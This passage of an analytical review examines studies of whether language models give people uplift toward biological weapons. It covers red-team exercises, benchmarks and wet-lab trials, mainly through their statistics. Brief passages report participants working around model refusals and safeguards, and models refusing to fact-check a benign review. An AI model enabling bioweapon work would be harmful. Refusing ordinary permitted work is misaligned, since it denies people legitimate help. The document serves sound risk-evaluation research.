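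Eight experts graded the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. The experts with the lowest and highest scores for a plan explained their reasons, and after discussion everyone submitted a final score. Mouton and colleagues combined the two averages into a single score:

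viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 3 on both gets a viability of 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although the ordinary average of each is 3. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either half of it fails.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
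| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points lower than the cells without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Neither model's cells scored significantly differently from the internet-only cells. No plan reached 7, the start of the scale's "satisfactory" range.

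Each score in the table belongs to a single team, so one unusual team could shift its column's average. The internet-only team in scenario 4, for instance, spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and got the lowest score of the four control teams.

Three extra cells, all with a model, show how much the people mattered. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells, apparently because its members read the published research diligently rather than because of the model's output. Its score may be somewhat generous, since only four experts graded the plan and it was graded without the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The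 15 scores covered a range of four points, while the difference between having a model and not having one was 0.22. Mouton and colleagues concluded that scores varied more with the make-up of a team than with access to a model.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* came out at the end of January 2024, the same month as RAND's final report. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, which put 25 people in each of four conditions. Participants in the internet-only conditions faced disqualification if they used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines.

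Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks around unrelated examples, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. An expert graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the grades. The main scores, each out of ten, were accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps) and completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out).

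| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI found no clear effect on how original the answers were, how long the tasks took or how difficult people found them. The gains in accuracy and completeness also weren't statistically significant by the rule OpenAI had chosen.

The argument over the study was largely about that rule. OpenAI ran a separate test for every score, on every task, in each of the two groups. Accuracy alone required ten tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce this risk, OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.5% to count as significant.

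The correction makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. With 25 people per condition, a one-sided test would detect it a little over half the time at the 5% level, but less than one time in five at the 0.5% level. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

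Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the test OpenAI should have run. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and that here the obvious question from the start was whether a language model makes people more accurate. He was right about the main question. A correction is reasonable for finding out which of the five tasks GPT-4 helped with, but it is a poor way to decide whether GPT-4 helped overall. OpenAI itself wrote that in this field a false negative could be far worse than a false positive, which is hard to reconcile with using a method designed to limit false positives.

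Some of Marcus's other arguments were weaker. When OpenAI counted how many experts scored at least 8 out of 10, the GPT-4 group led on all five tasks, and Marcus compared this to winning five coin tosses in a row, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results weren't independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. Marcus also pointed out that on one task four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one of 25 without it. A split at least that favourable to GPT-4 would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Overall, the data point towards a real gain for experts but don't establish its size.

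### How refusals affected the two trials

RAND's participants used models that could refuse. LLM A turned down so many detailed questions that its users often went back to the internet, and one cell said it "was hard to even use as a research assistant". LLM B was more forthcoming, but its users had to check its answers and sometimes ask repeatedly. (One cell that was happy with LLM B produced the lowest-scoring of the 12 plans, which is a reason not to rely on users' impressions.)

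The cells with LLM A did about as well as the control cells, which could have been because the model knew nothing useful or because it knew a good deal and refused to share it. Refusals are therefore a confounder, since the scores can't separate these explanations. Mouton and colleagues nonetheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models. They based this partly on the chat logs, in which they saw no critical information that gave the cells a meaningful advantage, but logs full of refusals don't show what a model would have said without them.

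Mouton and colleagues noted that they had not tested any models without safeguards. The RAND study therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards, which depends partly on a team's patience and skill in dealing with refusals.

OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. An automated check for refusals, which also picked up a few technical errors, flagged about 1% of the experts' conversations. The experts' gains therefore more closely reflect what the model contributed. They may still understate it, because the model couldn't browse the web or analyse data, and some participants with access never used it.

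The students, however, had the standard GPT-4. The same check flagged refusals in about 10% of their conversations, and OpenAI observed that they spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. Their 0.25-point gain in accuracy therefore measures uplift with safeguards in place, as in RAND's study.

Experts may benefit more from a model because they know what to ask, but refusals could also explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.25, since no student had the research version and no expert had the standard one. The research version also wrote longer lists and gave more figures. Longer answers may have raised the completeness scores in particular because, as OpenAI noted, people who search the internet don't always write down every relevant detail they find.

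### Why a null result is weak evidence of no effect

RAND's 12 published scores give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better for the effect of having a model. A gain of 0.8 points would raise the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, and the plan would still have multiple flaws. So the study is reasonable evidence that the models of 2023, with their refusals, didn't turn a typical team's poor plan into a workable one, though it can't rule out smaller gains.

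Mouton and colleagues said that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both statements look optimistic. An observed gap of 1.0 would have been at the edge of significance, so the study would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting 0.22 instead of 1.0 would take closer to twenty times as many cells.

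RAND's study had only about a 17% chance of detecting a half-point gain, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence against one. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the models add nothing and that they add half a point. If they learn only that the result was not significant, their probability of the gain should fall from 50% to about 47%. If the study had 95% power, the same result would lower it to 5%. The estimate itself is more informative than whether it was significant. Because RAND's estimate was slightly negative, it would lower the probability to about 25%. That is a real reduction, but a 25% chance of being wrong is still too high to clear a dangerous product.

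The researchers mostly acknowledged this. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and OpenAI said that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. The short summaries were worded less carefully. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" and thought it might be an overstatement, because the study had tested only planning. OpenAI's summary was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", but a failure to reach statistical significance doesn't establish an upper limit.

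Walsh also criticised how the studies turned written answers into numbers. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so somebody who got everything else right could score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. RAND's plans all scored poorly, but perhaps for different reasons, and comparing those reasons systematically might have shown where a better model would help.

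*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) described RAND's study as a test of GPT-4, although RAND never named the models it used. That omission is a problem, as Walsh argued at the time, because readers can't compare results across models without knowing which ones the participants used.

Walsh also saw a problem with who can run such studies. A company testing its own model has an apparent conflict of interest, but outside researchers, even with funding, don't automatically get access to unreleased or modified versions like the one OpenAI gave its experts.

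## Novices answering expert biology questions with a model

RAND and OpenAI needed experts to grade long written answers, but software can grade a static question-answer test. Evaluators can also give the same questions to experts, novices and a model by itself, and compare the scores. By 2025 models were outscoring experts on some of these tests, but nobody knew how close novices using a model could come to the model's own score. A trial published in February 2026 tried to measure this.

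### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test covers experiments that have gone wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on it. People from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC created the test, according to Chow in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built its virology test. SecureBio recruited virologists with an average of just under six years of research experience, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The team then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each question describes a laboratory scenario and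 asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test concentrates on methods that could be misused but leaves out some material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

Virologists set the expert baseline by answering questions matched to their declared specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They scored 22.1% on average.

In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. SecureBio also tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro already beat the median expert. Google had released that model in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published a measurement showing that models had passed the typical virologist on this test. By April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, which SecureBio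 reported was higher than the score of any expert who had taken the test.

### What a score of 22% means

It would be odd if virologists knew only a fifth of their own subject, and the score doesn't show that. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. There is no credit for getting most of them right. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes on different statements are independent, then on a question with *n* statements

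score = pⁿ

With five statements per question, the scores convert like this:

| | Test score | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3.1% | 50% |
| Virologists | 22.1% | 74% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 85% |

The real questions vary in length and mistakes probably aren't independent, so these conversions are rough. Still, o3's doubled score may reflect a fairly modest improvement on each statement.

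The answer key reflects only what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio took the results to mean that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying the consensus, while models are good at it because they have learned from the writing of many specialists. In a few cases, models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and SecureBio has asked how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

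Whether models beat experts in 2025 also depended on the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model beat the human average of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. But on 108 questions that asked for a written fix to a faulty laboratory protocol, every model scored below the median of 42% for 19 scientists with PhDs. A percentage from one test means little on another. The human average was 40% on the SecureBio questions and 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, although both are about troubleshooting virology.

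### What the tests leave out

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) treats the virology score as a "reasonable proxy" for useful ability. It argues that only a few hundred people have graduated from the top virology programmes, and that if hundreds of millions can get the same skills from a chatbot, the probability of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude. This assumes that anyone with access to the model gains the ability the score measures, and that the score covers most of what such a person would need.

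In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned the second assumption. They looked at the biological tests that eight AI companies had published. Fixed question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other two common tests, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Part of LAB-Bench asks models to spot errors that its designers put into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought many of the Proxy's questions resembled a science quiz.

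Models already scored close to full marks on most of the public question sets. Ho and Berg argued that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the questions omit much of the real work. Written questions don't test whether someone has practised manual skills or access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg didn't think these gaps proved that high-scoring models add little risk. Expert virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and many people already have laboratory access.

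Ho and Berg also complained that, for most tests outside the public question sets, companies had published too little for a reader to know what the test measured. In one of its trials, Anthropic set the threshold for serious concern at five times a baseline of 25%, which comes to 125%, and didn't say what the maximum score was. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but that can't explain leaving out the range of possible scores. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

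They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

A year later, Turner (2026) took up the same problem in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, which introduced a review, covering hundreds of papers, of what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner tried to have AI agents check the review's facts, but got refusals from nearly every model and did it by hand. Writing for SecureBio in *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) said that how scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question", even though all the leading developers cite SecureBio's tests.

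Better analysis of the scores can help a little. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Their analysis involved no novices, but it showed that many biology questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter more for real risks. An average over all the questions would partly hide those gains.

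### A trial with 57 novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI and SecureBio, ran the trial described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) They compared novices who had several models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks:

| Task set | Format | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose all correct statements | 60 | 1.5 hours |
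| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Choose all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Choose all correct statements | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Choose one answer | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Short answer | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Short answer | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Coding and design in several steps | 1 | 13 hours |

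Ten people without a science background, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through the first six sets over two months. Each alternated between tasks with models and tasks without. Because everyone in this group worked in both conditions, a difference between the conditions can't simply come from one group being cleverer, although anything a person learned from a model could carry over into later tasks without one. The other 47 people had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one task from the last two sets, and the researchers assigned them to a condition at random.

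The hundreds of answers to the six question sets came from only ten people, a small sample for conclusions about novices in general. Some of them also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they were beginners in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

Participants who answered questions earned $28 an hour and the programmers $50. Most of those doing the written tasks were staff working on site with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than someone pursuing their own goal. The platform logged every request to its models, and control participants had to use a search page without AI summaries, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone had used a chatbot elsewhere. A few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data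 on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked people not to look at the answers.

### The 4.16-fold gain

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without a model to just over 17% with one, an uplift ratio of about 3.5 as Vaccaro and colleagues define it. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) instead of the percentage correct. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to a final accuracy of roughly 12% to 27%. The effect is large and clear, much clearer than anything in the RAND and OpenAI trials.

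Accuracy rose 5.4-fold on the Virology Capabilities Test, from 5.1% to 27.7%, and 4.0-fold on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, from 10.4% to 41.3%.

Two features of the virology test push its ratio up. Its designers had removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search, which partly explains why people with only a web search scored very low. The strict marking also widens the gap. Under the same five-statement assumption as before, the share of statements the novices judged correctly rose from about 55%, barely better than guessing, to about 77%. The gain doesn't depend on the strict marking, though. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many choices each participant would have had to change to get the right answer, and people with models were closer at every checkpoint.

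The task with the 13-hour limit showed no uplift. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference well within chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on, and they suspect this removed the need to find the right source, where a model would have helped most. That is plausible, but only about 15 people did the task, so the comparison could have missed a real gain. The evidence for uplift comes mainly from much shorter tasks.

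### Beating the experts

Four of the task sets had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI. Novices with models outscored these experts on three of the four, including the virology test (27.7% against 22.2%) and the pathogen test (41.3% against 31.0%). They scored lower than the experts on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (25.3% against 32.5%).

The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had at most half an hour. Extra time alone wasn't enough for novices, since the control group's scores barely improved over the same hour and a half, but experts might have made better use of it. The experts also worked without models and might have been well ahead again if they had used them, so the result doesn't mean that expertise no longer matters.

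### Refusals during the trial

The models sometimes refused to answer, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe removing any refusals. Participants could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. In SecureBio's own testing, Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test, but only 11% of participants used it, and the group still did well on that test. The trial therefore measured the uplift from a collection of products, so a developer can't tell from it how much its own model contributed.

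The evidence for the most quoted safety finding, that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards, is weaker than it sounds. After each task, participants wrote a reflection, and a language model checked whether they had mentioned struggling with refusals. In 89.6% of cases they hadn't, but people may not mention every refusal they meet. The same automated coding also found refusals in the notes of 22% of participants who had no model to refuse them. The percentages fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so they probably count some people several times. Safeguards don't seem to have prevented a large gain, but the trial doesn't show how often they hindered participants.

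### Why models alone often did better

Zhang and colleagues also gave many of the questions to models with no human involved. The last column follows the second ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed, and a figure below 1 means the models did better alone.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
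| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

People using a model can do worse than the model alone if they don't just copy its answers, and most participants didn't. In the coded notes, 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when the answers differed. Checking is usually a good idea, but it only helps if the person checking can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

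Suppose a model is right on 50% of questions, and a novice who overrules it is right on 5%. If the novice follows the model on half the questions, chosen without any real insight into when it is wrong, the expected score is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

which is close to what happened on the molecular biology test. Strict marking makes overruling especially costly, because changing a single choice in a correct answer loses the whole question. Zhang and colleagues did find that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and it could be that people deferred more on questions where the models were obviously sure of themselves.

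The comparison is also biased, because the best model on a test is known only after the answers are marked, while a participant had to choose a model beforehand.

Humanity's Last Exam is the main exception, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is more valuable on open-ended questions. They may be right, but the evidence is limited. The set had only 18 questions, so 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers. It was also one of the two sets whose questions participants had found online.

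### A ceiling or a forecast

People tend to treat a model's static score as either a forecast of how its users will score or a limit on what users could get from the model even if they used it perfectly. On the first reading, if the model gets 44% on expert virology questions, its users will too.

A model's own score was a poor forecast of how novices would do with its help. On the molecular biology test, the novices scored about half of what the models scored by themselves. The argument in AI Frontiers that a chatbot gives hundreds of millions of people a virologist's skills is therefore overstated, especially for people who never use one. After finishing the virology test, some of the experts told SecureBio that a model as good as they were would greatly increase their productivity, but all of them said they didn't use language models in their work. That was in early 2025, and many more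 scientists use them now. These results don't prove the sceptics right, however, since novices who used only half of a model's ability still outscored virologists on virology questions.

It is more reasonable to read a model's static test score as a ceiling on what novices can achieve with its help, but they can exceed it. A static test usually gives the model one attempt, whereas a person can ask several models, search the web and spend an hour on follow-up questions. Refusals can also lower a model's score while its users get their answers from another model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average model scored 10.7% and the novices using models scored 27.8%. If that result is sound, even a low static score is less reassuring than Ho and Berg suggested.

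The gap between the model's score and its users' scores may also shrink as people get better at using models and as AI agents need less help from them. For developers choosing safeguards that must last for years, the model's own score may be the safer guide to what users will eventually achieve with it, even though most of these novices scored lower in 2025.

### A correct answer on a screen

Every task in this trial ended with an answer submitted on a computer. The experts who wrote the questions had already done part of the work, because each question set out the relevant facts and many listed the possible answers. A beginner whose experiment has failed must notice that something is wrong and work out which details matter before asking for help. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise. It argues that beginners can learn enough to ask them from manuals,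 tutorials and the models themselves, but the trial did not test this.

When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with a model and about 35% without one. A confident mistake loses one mark in a test, but in a laboratory it could waste weeks of work and materials. However, a laboratory gives feedback that the test didn't, and someone whose experiment fails can go back to the model and try again.

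In an earlier essay, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner compared these results with a laboratory trial from the same month, in which models did not significantly raise the number of novices who completed a full set of hands-on tasks. Turner concluded that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The two trials used different people, tasks and measures of success, so comparing them can't show exactly how much of the gain is lost in the laboratory. Neither trial covers the case Turner considers most in need of study, in which a novice uses a model to plan work that trained staff or automated equipment carry out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and the written tests would be a better guide to the risk.

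## The Active Site laboratory trial and its reanalysis

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models outscored virologists on written questions but did no laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested novices in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials, in the summer of 2025. It is the largest public trial of this kind. The group with models completed the main set of tasks slightly less often than the group without, although most of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected models to help a good deal.

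### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describes 153 participants from the Boston area. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so a "novice" here was new to the laboratory but not necessarily to biology. (Whether novices are the right people to study is a separate question, which Anthropic's trials with experts raise more directly.)

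An independent statistician assigned 76 people at random to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. There were five tasks:

- micropipetting, a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid
- cell culture
- molecular cloning
- virus production
- RNA quantification

The core sequence of tasks was cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the team kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine them into anything dangerous. Participants got an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked.

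The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and received new models as they came out. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Refusals learned in training may have remained, but they probably mattered little on harmless tasks.

The team blocked AI tools for the control group on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. It also blocked email and messaging in both groups so that nobody could get help from a friend. Four of the 76 control participants later admitted occasionally using AI for help with the study, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion. All participants had taken the same four-hour course in using models before the random assignment.

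The team preregistered the trial by publicly recording its main outcome before participants started work. It registered a detailed analysis plan later, but before learning which results belonged to which group. These steps make it harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards. Participants knew whether they had a model, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. They relied mostly on instrument readings and fixed criteria, which leave less room for judgement than RAND's scale from 1 to 9. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what its own staff could achieve under the same conditions, but it was still blinded to group assignment at the time.

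The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the trial. It and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the advisory board. Funders advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

### Nine people completed the core sequence

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.759).

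Active Site published the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The model group did better than the internet group on two of the three core tasks but finished behind it overall. In the model group, 12 people succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, but only four succeeded at both. In the internet group, 14 succeeded at cloning, nine at virus production and five at both. If two of the model users who succeeded at only one of these tasks had succeeded at both, the model group would have finished ahead.

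The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the p-value was 0.059. That is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but which side it fell on isn't very important. The team had first registered a simpler test, which would have given a p-value of about 0.04 (without a correction for small samples). While still blinded, it switched to a stricter test because there were so few successes on other tasks. However, the team tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. With the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in its GPT-4 trial, the cut-off would have been 0.0125, and the p-value for cell culture would have been far above it.

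Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture success was wider, at 79.7% for model users and 62.5% for the control group (p = 0.025). Attendance wasn't random, so this comparison is more open to bias than one that includes everyone who was randomly assigned. Model users also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

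With only nine successes to compare, the team also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the comparison group. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.) The exception was the last step of cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead on many steps. A statistical analysis that treats each person's furthest step as a single result put the probability that models helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

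The team also combined the success rates from all five tasks in one Bayesian analysis. It assigns each participant a skill level and assumes that the effect of access to an AI model is related but not identical across tasks. The estimate for a task with few successes therefore also uses data from the other tasks. For a typical task of this kind, the analysis estimates that AI models multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that they increase it.

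For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio was 0.79. Results from other tasks, especially cell culture, raised the estimate. Using them this way is reasonable if a model that helps with one laboratory task tends to help with others, but the cloning results are a reason to doubt that. The team also chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. The 1.42 figure is therefore not a measured effect in the way that 5.2% and 6.6% are measured rates.

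A modest gain on each task could become a large one over a whole project if success on each task were independent. Multiplying the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9. But success on the tasks in this trial was far from independent. In the internet group, 6.6% of participants managed both cloning and virus production, compared with about 2% expected if the two were independent. A few able people did well at several tasks, with or without a model.

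### How participants used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than with any single website. When the team asked both groups at the end which resources had helped most, YouTube ranked above every individual model. Video can show how a healthy dish of cells looks or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to describe in writing. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the group had models from three companies. People who found AI helpful could split their votes among several products, while YouTube had no close rival.

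Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models were helping less, while participants without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at cell culture. The models may still have helped, because people who are stuck have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit. 40% of the group never uploaded a picture, even though some models could have examined a photograph of a failing experiment. The trial measured what novices got out of the models after four hours of training, which may be well below what a practised user could get.

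### How the baseline weakened the trial

If almost everyone in an uplift study's control group succeeds without a model, there is little room for a model to improve the success rate. The comparison depends on a few people if almost nobody succeeds in either group. Researchers therefore have to guess the success rates before deciding how many participants they need.

Active Site based its guesses on pilot work:

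| Task | Internet, assumed | Internet, observed | Models, assumed | Models, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumed rate for cell culture in the control group was almost exactly right, but cloning and virus production were far harder than the pilot work had suggested. At the assumed rates, a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference, and about 45 people in total would have completed the core sequence, but only nine did.

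*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the trial was left with about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. From a baseline of 6.6%, those odds ratios mean success rates of about 12% and 17%, so the trial would probably have missed the effect of a model that nearly doubled the number of people who finished. With five successes in the control group, the model group needed 13 to reach significance. A new trial would need roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as this one had, to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 12%.

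Despite its low power, the trial is fairly strong evidence about the absolute difference, though weak evidence about the ratio. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. For these people, tasks and models, the results clearly rule out the gain of nearly 22 points that the design assumed. They don't rule out a gain of 5 points, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

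### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before they knew it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the panel as 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them.

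Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, even though they presumably knew the laboratory work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But although they badly overestimated how many people would succeed, their two medians imply an uplift ratio of only 1.3, lower than the superforecasters' 2. (A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed, and there were just 17 virologists.)

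The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size seems about right for a single trial that tested one route and had low statistical power.

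Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the outbreak risk would change if a repeat trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, and their median estimate rose to 0.7%. But the forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the model group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had the opposite problem with its baseline. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the pilot, in which ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a three-day task with harmless materials. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. Each person could try twice.

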